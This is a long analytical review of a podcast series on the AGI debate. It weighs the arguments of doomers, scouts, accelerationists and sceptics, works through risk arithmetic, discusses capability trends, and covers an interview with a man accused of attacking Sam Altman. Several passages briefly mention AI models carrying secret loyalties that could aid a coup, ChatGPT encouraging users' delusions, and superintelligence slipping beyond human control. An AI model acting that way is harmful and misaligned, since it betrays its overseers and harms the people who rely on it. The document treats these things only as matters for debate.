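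He expects ordinary people in that country to lose their influence too. In his account, democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because people's work was so useful. Once AI can do every economically useful task, people will no longer be able to sell their labour and will have to live on what they own or what the government gives them. Rulers will also need fewer human soldiers, who can refuse an order. A president with a robot army trained to be loyal to one person could stay in office illegally, and MacAskill thinks the head of an AI company might also be able to stage a coup.

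Oil states provide some evidence for this. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and many are autocratic, though political scientists disagree about how much of that is due to oil. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. If AI is similar, it makes sense to build the safeguards before the money arrives, as the scouts want.

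It also makes MacAskill's optimism about wealth less convincing. He says that AI could make everyone in the world a millionaire many times over, and that if total wealth grows a hundredfold, people shouldn't care so much about the size of their share. But people with no bargaining power would depend on the owners' generosity to get any share at all.

MacAskill's wider argument is longtermism, the view that society should do much more to improve the lives of future generations. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. His best guess is that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s. If he is right, people alive today will make choices about it that affect everyone who comes later.

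Mills asks why it would be bad to stop, or even to pause for too long. MacAskill replies that about 100 million people die every year (the true figure is nearer 60 million), many of them for lack of medicine or scientific understanding, and that AI could also relieve poverty. He would prefer to make AI safe without waiting years or decades.

That answer is about people alive now, and MacAskill's own longtermism seems to point the other way. Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on a utilitarian view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. MacAskill could reply that a pause might not reduce the risk at all, for example if a more reckless developer used it to catch up. That would be a good reply, but it depends on who would use the time rather than on how many people would die during the pause.

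### What the scouts ask for

The episode is much stronger on the dangers than on what to do about them. Boeree mainly asks for diplomacy with China. She admires how the Americans and Russians cut their nuclear arsenals in steps, each checking the other's progress. She also wants the public to learn that the common enemy is the trap rather than a rival country.

MacAskill wants to make sure that nobody can use AI to stage a coup. When Mills asks how, MacAskill mostly describes other ways a coup could happen. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, had already made more practical recommendations, including inspecting models for secret loyalties and training them to refuse to help anyone seize power. In February 2026 MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single developer of superintelligence, although China is unlikely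 to find this reassuring.

Mills's questions to the scouts are mostly friendly. He suggests to MacAskill that the billions the companies spend on safety, without any law forcing them to, are cause for hope. MacAskill agrees, and points out that the heads of Exxon and Chevron did nothing comparable about climate change in the 1970s. But he calls the effort "very, very far from sufficient" and says that hostility towards China is making matters worse. Mills also asks Boeree whether she is a bit of an accelerationist herself. She says that depends on what is accelerating, and calls herself a "wisdom accelerator" who wants faster progress in the institutions that manage technology.

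### Three reasons for speed

The episode *The Accelerationists* (2025) opens at AI for Good, a United Nations conference in Geneva. The neuroscientist Olivier Oullier fits Mills with a headset that reads brain waves. Guido de Croon shows a flapping drone that could one day check every tomato plant in a greenhouse, and the geneticist David Sinclair describes a pill to reverse ageing. The opening is appealing, but none of these projects obviously requires superintelligence, and the treaty Soares wants would probably allow them all.

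Mills then describes three groups who want to go fast. The heads of the big laboratories, such as Altman, Musk and Amodei, accept that AGI could be catastrophic, but they think the best protection is to build a safe one before somebody else builds a dangerous one. Investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen think people have exaggerated the danger and that technology has nearly always made life better. The third group is socialist. Alex Williams, who teaches at the University of East Anglia, says people waste billions of hours on work that machines could probably do already, and that ending that work would be "a global social good".

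These positions have little in common apart from their support for moving fast. Proof that AI was dangerous would seriously weaken Andreessen's case but not Amodei's, because Amodei already thinks it is dangerous. Amodei is arguing from inside the trap that Boeree describes. Williams's argument works only if workers share in what the machines produce, as he recognizes. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), he and Nick Srnicek called for a basic income alongside full automation. Mills leaves out the basic income, and without it the workers Williams wants to liberate look much like the powerless workers MacAskill describes.

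### Hoffman and the total risk

Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI who sat on its board, dislikes being called an accelerationist. Mills asks how he can tell people to worry that AI is coming too slowly when some experts fear extinction. Hoffman answers that existential risk "is a portfolio" that also includes nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change. He argues that AI adds a risk of its own but could reduce the others, and he expects the total to fall.

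The claim is easy to test with numbers, though Hoffman gives none. Suppose the other risks add up to 5% over a century, and AI would cut them to 2%. Without AI, humanity has a 95% chance of getting through. With AI, and treating the risks as independent, it has to survive both the remaining 2% and AI's own risk, which we can call *a*:

0.98 × (1 − *a*) must be greater than 0.95, so *a* must be less than about 3.1%.

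Even if AI removed every other risk, its own risk would have to be below 5%. Musk and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger both estimate it at 10% or more, far above either limit. Hoffman could say that the other risks are larger than 5%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to a little under 9% for the next century, but he put AI itself at 10%. AI might also make some of the other risks worse, and MacAskill lists man-made pandemics among his main fears. Hoffman's argument therefore works only if AI's own risk is quite low, and he gives no reason to think it is.

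Even if he is right, the argument doesn't show how fast to go, because it compares building AI with never building it. If AI's risk is 3%, which just passes the test, building now gives a total risk of about 4.9%, slightly better than 5%. But if ten more years of safety research would reduce AI's risk to 1%, the total would be only about 3.5%, including about half a percent of other risk during the wait. On these numbers, waiting improves the odds of survival if it cuts AI's risk by more than about half a percentage point. Hoffman's argument is a good answer to someone who wants to ban AI forever, but MacAskill could accept it and still ask for more time.

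Hoffman's case for speed therefore rests on his other claim, that people won't slow down together. He says he has never seen people talk, agree and then stop doing something significant, but this has happened. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and settled rules for them the next year at Asilomar, where Tegmark's guests later met. These were far smaller sacrifices than giving up superintelligence would be, so they don't show that a deal on AI is likely.

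Hoffman adds that if you tell everyone to slow down, only the conscientious will listen, which leaves AI development to the careless. This is a strong objection to voluntary restraint, but it doesn't apply to the laws Soares and Leahy want, which would bind the careless too.

Mills reminds Hoffman that he has met Hinton and Bengio and that both are seriously alarmed. Hoffman says he respects them, but that scientists make mistakes, and that some on the Manhattan Project thought an atomic bomb would break the Earth's crust. The better-known fear, which Soares mentions, was that a bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists took that fear seriously enough to check it, so Hoffman's example does little to support ignoring alarmed scientists. Hoffman also thinks the two men distrust companies and would rather universities did the work, which only companies can now afford.

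Mills's other questions get shorter answers:

- Was there too much fear at OpenAI before Amodei left? Hoffman says yes, moderately, among some individuals.
- Would public debates between the three camps help? Fundamentally yes, he says, though fear is always more persuasive.
- The Industrial Revolution brought disease, labour riots and eventually communism. Will this be as bad? "I hope not," says Hoffman, who admits that it could be. He suggests policies like Roosevelt's New Deal, and using AI itself, to make the change less painful.

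### Verdon and effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, also known as "Beff Jezos", runs the AI hardware company Extropic. He co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism. He says that around 2021 and 2022 he saw altruists turning into doomers and spreading pessimism through the AI labs. In response, he set out to flood the internet with optimism, which he describes as defence against a "mind bioweapon".

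Verdon's argument rests on hyperstition, the idea that a belief can come true by changing how people act. He thinks fear has done this in housing, medicine and education, because frightened people hand power to regulators, who then make it too expensive to build anything. He offers himself as proof that optimism works too, since he started with an anonymous account and ended up influencing American policy.

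That is a reasonable point about housing, because people's decisions cause most of the problem there. But whether a superintelligence would obey its makers depends on how they build it. Confidence won't change that, except perhaps by making them less careful.

Mills asks whether people should expect mass unemployment. Verdon replies that the whole point of accelerationism is growth and prosperity, so to say that it would make people poorer "doesn't make sense". He is stating a goal without showing that accelerationism would achieve it. An economy can grow while many of the people in it lose their incomes, which is what MacAskill fears.

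Mills then asks Verdon why he doesn't join the scouts, who want the same future but with more preparation. Verdon is glad that some people study alignment, but he worries about a "cottage industry" of safety staff arguing for their own salaries. He also doesn't think most of the capital should go to safety research, though none of the scouts asks for that much.

When Mills presses Verdon on whether safety research is useless, he calls his view subtle. He says central banks steer an economy with one knob, the interest rate, without really controlling it, and people may get a few such knobs for AI. He expects some legislation, but thinks markets will do more than rules to keep AI's incentives in line with ours. He also doesn't think "we'll have control forever over these systems". Leahy's whole case starts from the worry that people will lose control. A central bank can correct a mistake the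 next year, but Verdon doesn't explain why people would get a second chance with a superintelligence.

He may not find the prospect as frightening as most listeners do. In 2022 he helped write the founding notes of e/acc, which express no particular loyalty to biological life as the basis of intelligence. On air he talks about cheap tutors, free doctors and new factories, and ends by telling people to be optimistic and build something. If Mills had brought up the notes, listeners would have better understood what they were being asked to join.

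### Agreed limits in 2026

On 30 November 2026, a year after these episodes, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even with perfect alignment, something far beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

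This is much more specific than the Asilomar promise, partly because OpenAI has suggested something to measure. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a minimum score.

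Hoffman's view of human nature would not lead you to expect one of the industry's fiercest competitors even to ask for shared limits. But the limits are only a proposal, and if they bound only American companies, they would do little about the race with China that frightens Boeree.

Perplexity also measures only part of what a model can do. A company could stay within a limit on text prediction and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If a company can secretly get around the limit, its rivals still have the same reason to rush.

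## Is the division into three camps fair, and what did critics say?

Chloe Walker, a British critic, much prefers the first five episodes of the series to the last three. In Podcast Review's *The Last Invention Concludes with Blind Optimism on AI*, she praises the history for explaining a great deal without talking down to anyone. She finds the episodes on the camps vaguer because their guests mostly speculate about the future. Her main complaint is that a series that claimed to be neutral ended with the accelerationists, when it should have ended with the scouts, whom she sees as the middle ground. She says the hosts "giddily" describe the inventions they saw in Geneva and later offer "no pushback whatsoever" to a guest preaching blind optimism.

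Walker's complaint is one critic's opinion, and Apple Podcasts named episode 1 among the best episodes of 2025. But the complaint is specific enough to check against the transcripts.

### How Mills questions each camp

The three episodes are almost the same length, so airtime isn't the problem. The table compares them, counting adverts in the running times.

| | 6. The AI Doomers | 7. The Scouts | 8. The Accelerationists |
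|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 57 minutes | 55 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Main interviews | Leahy, Soares | Boeree, MacAskill | Hoffman, Verdon |
| Mills's main challenges | Lost benefits, China, human nature, past prophets of doom | Almost none | Extinction, Hinton and Bengio's alarm, unemployment, the case for preparing, social upheaval |
| How the interviews end | Soares says we need to back off | Boeree says the common enemy is the competitive trap | Hoffman says a very painful transition is possible |

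Walker is right about the passage she describes. Near the end of his interview with Verdon, Mills asks whether accelerationism might "inspire and unite people". He then suggests that refusing to be afraid helps bring about a better future. Verdon agrees and says if you believe you can make the future better, you will. Mills doesn't ask how that would work. The Geneva opening is just as soft, with about eight minutes of marvels and no critical questions.

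After Verdon speaks, however, Mills asks Hoffman about the misery that came with the Industrial Revolution, and Hoffman admits something similar could happen again. The Last Invention then plays a montage that includes sceptics, one of whom dismisses AGI as "a belief system that we're making God in a box". Episodes 6 and 7 end without any dissent.

The scouts had the easiest interviews. Mills mostly invites MacAskill and Boeree to explain themselves, and at one point gives Boeree a long speech about how bringing AGI safely into the world would be "an amazing thing to devote your life to". Walker wanted him to end with the scouts, but that would have been less neutral than the ending she criticises, because he named that camp himself and questioned it least.

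The order does give the accelerationists the advantage of answering the others. Mills puts Hinton's and Bengio's warnings to Hoffman, and the scouts' position to Verdon, but Soares and Leahy never get to reply to Hoffman's claim that AI will lower the total risk of extinction. The doomers benefit from the order too, because their episode comes straight after the one about Hinton and Bengio's change of heart, which is a strong introduction to their case. A joint debate would have been fairer to everyone. Mills asks Hoffman whether society needs debates between the camps, but the series doesn't stage one.

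### Mills's defence of his approach

Four days after the last main episode, Mills explained his choices in Digital Disruption's *How AI Will Save Humanity* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Geoff Nielson. He said he could have sorted the debate in "eight or nine different ways" and chose the three camps with the most influence. He sees his job as suspending his own biases and helping each camp "put their best foot forward".

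That explains his habit of restating a guest's answer more clearly than the guest gave it. This is a reasonable way to teach people what others believe, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs are right, and it can make weak arguments sound stronger than they were. Mills partly admits this about the accelerationists. He told Nielson that they pitch their vision less inspiringly than he was doing, and that they haven't worked as hard on their case as the doomers have, because they are winning.

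He also disclosed his own leanings. He grew up in a fundamentalist faith, expecting the apocalypse in his lifetime, and left it with an "allergy" to anything apocalyptic. When he began reporting on AI, most of his friends were doomers, and he leaned towards the doomers and scouts until about the spring of 2025. By November he found all three camps compelling. Because he had only recently come to take the accelerationists seriously, he might well have gone easy on them, though he could equally have overcorrected for his allergy in episode 6.

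His reason for leaving out the sceptics is less convincing. He said they weren't much of a force in the conversation closest to the technology, and promised to return to them later. But people who think AGI is a fantasy seldom join companies trying to build it, so you would expect few sceptics there whether or not they are right. That criterion suits a story about what AI companies believe, but Mills also wants the public to decide whether to believe them, and for that the sceptics matter a great deal.

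*Transcript Metaphor Audit*, the automated language analysis, makes a related criticism of episode 1. It finds that Mills starts out sceptical of Brock's story but soon shifts from reporting the AI insiders' claims to stating them as facts, as in his line "the AGI now becomes the AI inventor". In context, a listener may hear this as a summary of somebody else's scenario. Still, the series spent eight episodes on what to do about AGI before giving one to people who doubt that it is coming.

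### Insults, compliments and hidden disagreements

Some of the labels are more flattering than others. "Doomer" began as an insult, and many of the people it describes still hear it as one. "Scout" is a compliment, since a scout goes ahead to look out for everyone else. Verdon is proud to be called an "accelerationist", but Hoffman, the other person chosen to represent that camp, rejects the name. "Stop", "prepare" and "speed up" would have been fairer labels, though less vivid.

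A bigger problem is that the camps mix up how dangerous superintelligence is with whether anyone can stop people from building it. Mills told Nielson that the scouts think it is probably too late to stop. That is a prediction about politics, and a person could accept it while being as frightened as Soares.

The same confusion puts Amodei and Andreessen in one camp, though only Andreessen thinks the danger is exaggerated. If Amodei came to believe that a treaty would hold, he would have more in common with Soares than with Andreessen. Some people are hard to place even by Mills's own definitions. He described Bostrom, a guest in the scouts' episode, as a scout bordering on an accelerationist, "depending on the day of the week".

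Sorting people by belief also draws attention away from their financial interests. Mills thinks the heads of the AI companies sincerely believe they have a duty to build AGI first. He says former OpenAI employees have told him that staff there talk over lunch about destroying the world. The founders' private emails support his view, and he may well be right. But people can sincerely hold a belief that also makes them very rich, and the money makes it easier to keep believing it.

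The three camps leave out critics who care most about the harm AI is doing now. On the KQED podcast *Close All Tabs*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), argued that boosters and doomers are alike in telling the public that immensely powerful AI is on its way. Bender and Hanna think people should question whether such AI is inevitable.

The main run does mention present harms, but mostly as warnings about something worse. When Soares talks about people whom ChatGPT encouraged in their delusions, he says his point is "not like, oh no, AI hurt people". He calls that an important issue for the companies to fix, then returns to superintelligence. A family dealing with a psychotic relative would care most about the harm itself. Karen Hao, who has reported extensively on the industry's treatment of workers and its use of land and water, is a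 guest in three episodes, but the series uses her mainly as a historian of OpenAI.

Bender and Hanna's argument also has a weakness, because the fact that both camps expect powerful AI is not evidence that the expectation is wrong. But a reporter could take the risk of extinction seriously and still give an episode to people who want the companies to answer for what their products do today.

### The sceptics get their episode

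On 20 February 2026, three months after the main run, Longview partly filled the gap with *The AI Skeptics*. At about 76 minutes, it is much longer than any of the three camp episodes, but it had to cover three very different views.

Ed Zitron, a publicist who writes a newsletter attacking the technology industry, represents the view that AI is a con. *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, a hostile piece from Things I Know Nothing About, gives the most detailed account of his interview. In that account, Zitron calls AI a marketing term for whatever companies can raise money for, says the technology is at its limits, and suggests that Hinton's warnings are advertising. When Mills brings up the OpenAI founders' emails, Zitron dismisses the founders as rich men showing off.

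The advertising theory fits Hinton badly. He left Google so that he could speak freely, and he has told the public that the technology may kill them. The theory is more plausible for a chief executive who is raising money, but the emails are evidence against it, because they show the founders expressing the same fears to each other in private. Zitron also asks why Hinton doesn't seem to care about Black people in poor neighbourhoods made ill by data centres. Things I Know Nothing About calls this changing the subject. It does change the subject as a reply to Hinton, but it is also a fair question about present harm, and the series should have included a guest who would have raised it first.

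Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the industry is wrong to pursue AGI through large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. He has argued for years that these models pick up patterns without forming a reliable picture of the world, so they make confident mistakes that more data and bigger computers won't fix. He thinks AGI needs new ideas, such as combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

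Marcus is sceptical about the method and timetable for building AGI, but he could still share the scouts' fears. In a 2024 conversation on The Good Fight, he said that superior AI might seriously threaten humanity when it does arrive.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI may transform society but expects this to take decades. He and Sayash Kapoor make the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which separates inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. If AI follows the same course, society will have time to notice problems and fix them, much as it did with cars.

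This view would have made a good fourth camp. It is the most serious challenge to the series' framing because it is an argument that AI is important but not urgent.

### The sceptics and the forecast after a year

The main series is based on the assumption that AGI may be close. In episode 1, Kevin Roose estimates that it is about two to five years away, which would mean between late 2027 and late 2030. MacAskill's best guess is the early 2030s. Neither date has arrived, but there is now better evidence about how AI is progressing.

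Zitron's claim that the technology had reached its limits was wrong. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models were reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have grown more than fivefold in the nine months after Zitron's interview came out.

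If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, after two and a half more doublings, around September 2027. This makes Roose's range look reasonable but doesn't confirm it, because the tasks are largely software problems with answers a tester can check, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs. AGI in the series' sense would have to learn nearly any mental task, including ones where nobody can say exactly what a good answer is.

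Marcus has a partial defence. The best systems now do much more than predict text. They practise on problems through reinforcement learning, run programs and check their own work with other software. He can say that he had been asking for additions of this kind. But these systems were built around large language models, and progress since his interview has been far faster than you would expect if that were the wrong approach.

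Narayanan's argument has held up best because it was about adoption. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau figure that a quarter of American businesses use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, a share that had not risen.

These figures don't address the doomers' fear that a system will improve itself inside the company that built it, which could happen before most offices have started using AI. Narayanan's reassurance depends on AI needing the slow cooperation of the outside world to become truly powerful. This disagreement is arguably more useful to air than the question of whether Altman means what he says.

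### Klein and Bannon

The follow-up interviews also covered politics. One was with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist at the New York Times. Another, *"Build the AI Wall" with Steve Bannon*, featured Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Joe Allen, who covers technology for Bannon's show *War Room*. According to Longview, the two wanted to break up the big technology companies, force AI laboratories to be open about their work, and stop Washington from overriding state laws on AI.

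Bannon doesn't fit any of the three camps. He talks about AI as a turning point for the whole species, as Soares might, but he also attacks "techno-feudalism" and worries about lost jobs, which sounds more like the left. Mills had told Nielson in November that AI had not yet split Americans along party lines, and Bannon's interview supports that claim.

### The interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama

The most troubling follow-up, *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words*, came out on 16 April 2026. In it, Mills interviewed Daniel Moreno-Gama, the Texan accused of trying to kill Altman. When it came out, Moreno-Gama was 20 and in custody without bail. He faced 13 felony charges, including attempted murder, and there were both state and federal cases against him. His lawyer said that he is autistic and had been in a mental health crisis, and accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case.

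Mills had recorded the interview in late January for a story about political violence. Longview found Moreno-Gama on the Discord server of the group Stop AI, where he was asking whether talking about violence would get him banned. In the interview, he said that his remark about "Luigi-ing" technology executives was only a provocation and that people should exhaust peaceful means first. When Mills asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, Moreno-Gama answered "no comment". His objection to killing Altman was practical rather than moral: he said it would not be wise, because one person couldn't make much difference.

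Mills says he released the interview because of the attack and the growing number of threats against AI developers and lawmakers who vote on data centres. He also wanted listeners to judge Moreno-Gama's state of mind for themselves. These are good reasons, because recordings of someone explaining such beliefs months before an alleged attack are rare, and this one may help others recognise the signs.

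The episode should have handled this material more carefully. Its title calls Moreno-Gama the attacker, and Mills writes in the accompanying post that he attacked Altman's home, though no court had tried him. The episode also quotes a document that police say he was carrying and believe he wrote to inspire others. Mills doesn't say whether anyone at Longview thought about warning Altman or the police in January. Staying silent was defensible, because Moreno-Gama had described no plan and had backed away from his earlier words. But Mills should have explained the decision, since it is the first thing many listeners will wonder about.

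Moreno-Gama named Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Leahy as influences, and said he had never heard the other side answer their arguments properly. He told Mills that Edison and Gutenberg never said there was "a one in four chance everybody dies", and he compared AI to a bridge whose engineer gives it a 25% chance of collapse. Soares uses nearly the same comparison in episode 6, where he also misreads Amodei's 25% as a chance of extinction. There is no evidence that the number led anyone to violence, and Soares uses it to argue for a treaty. But the number has clearly spread, and a reporter who doesn't correct the misreading helps spread it further.

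Mills repeats the problem in his post when he writes that Moreno-Gama's assessment of the risk is "in step with" that of many leading researchers and some chief executives. Some researchers do think extinction is likely, but the chief executives' published estimates are lower.

PauseAI, a campaign group that Moreno-Gama says he joined in 2024, strongly condemned the attack, as did Yudkowsky. Altman called for calm and warned about the power of words. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* agreed that anxiety about AI must not turn into violence, but called his appeal hollow because he had spent a decade warning about AI and his company was now spending money to fight democratic oversight.
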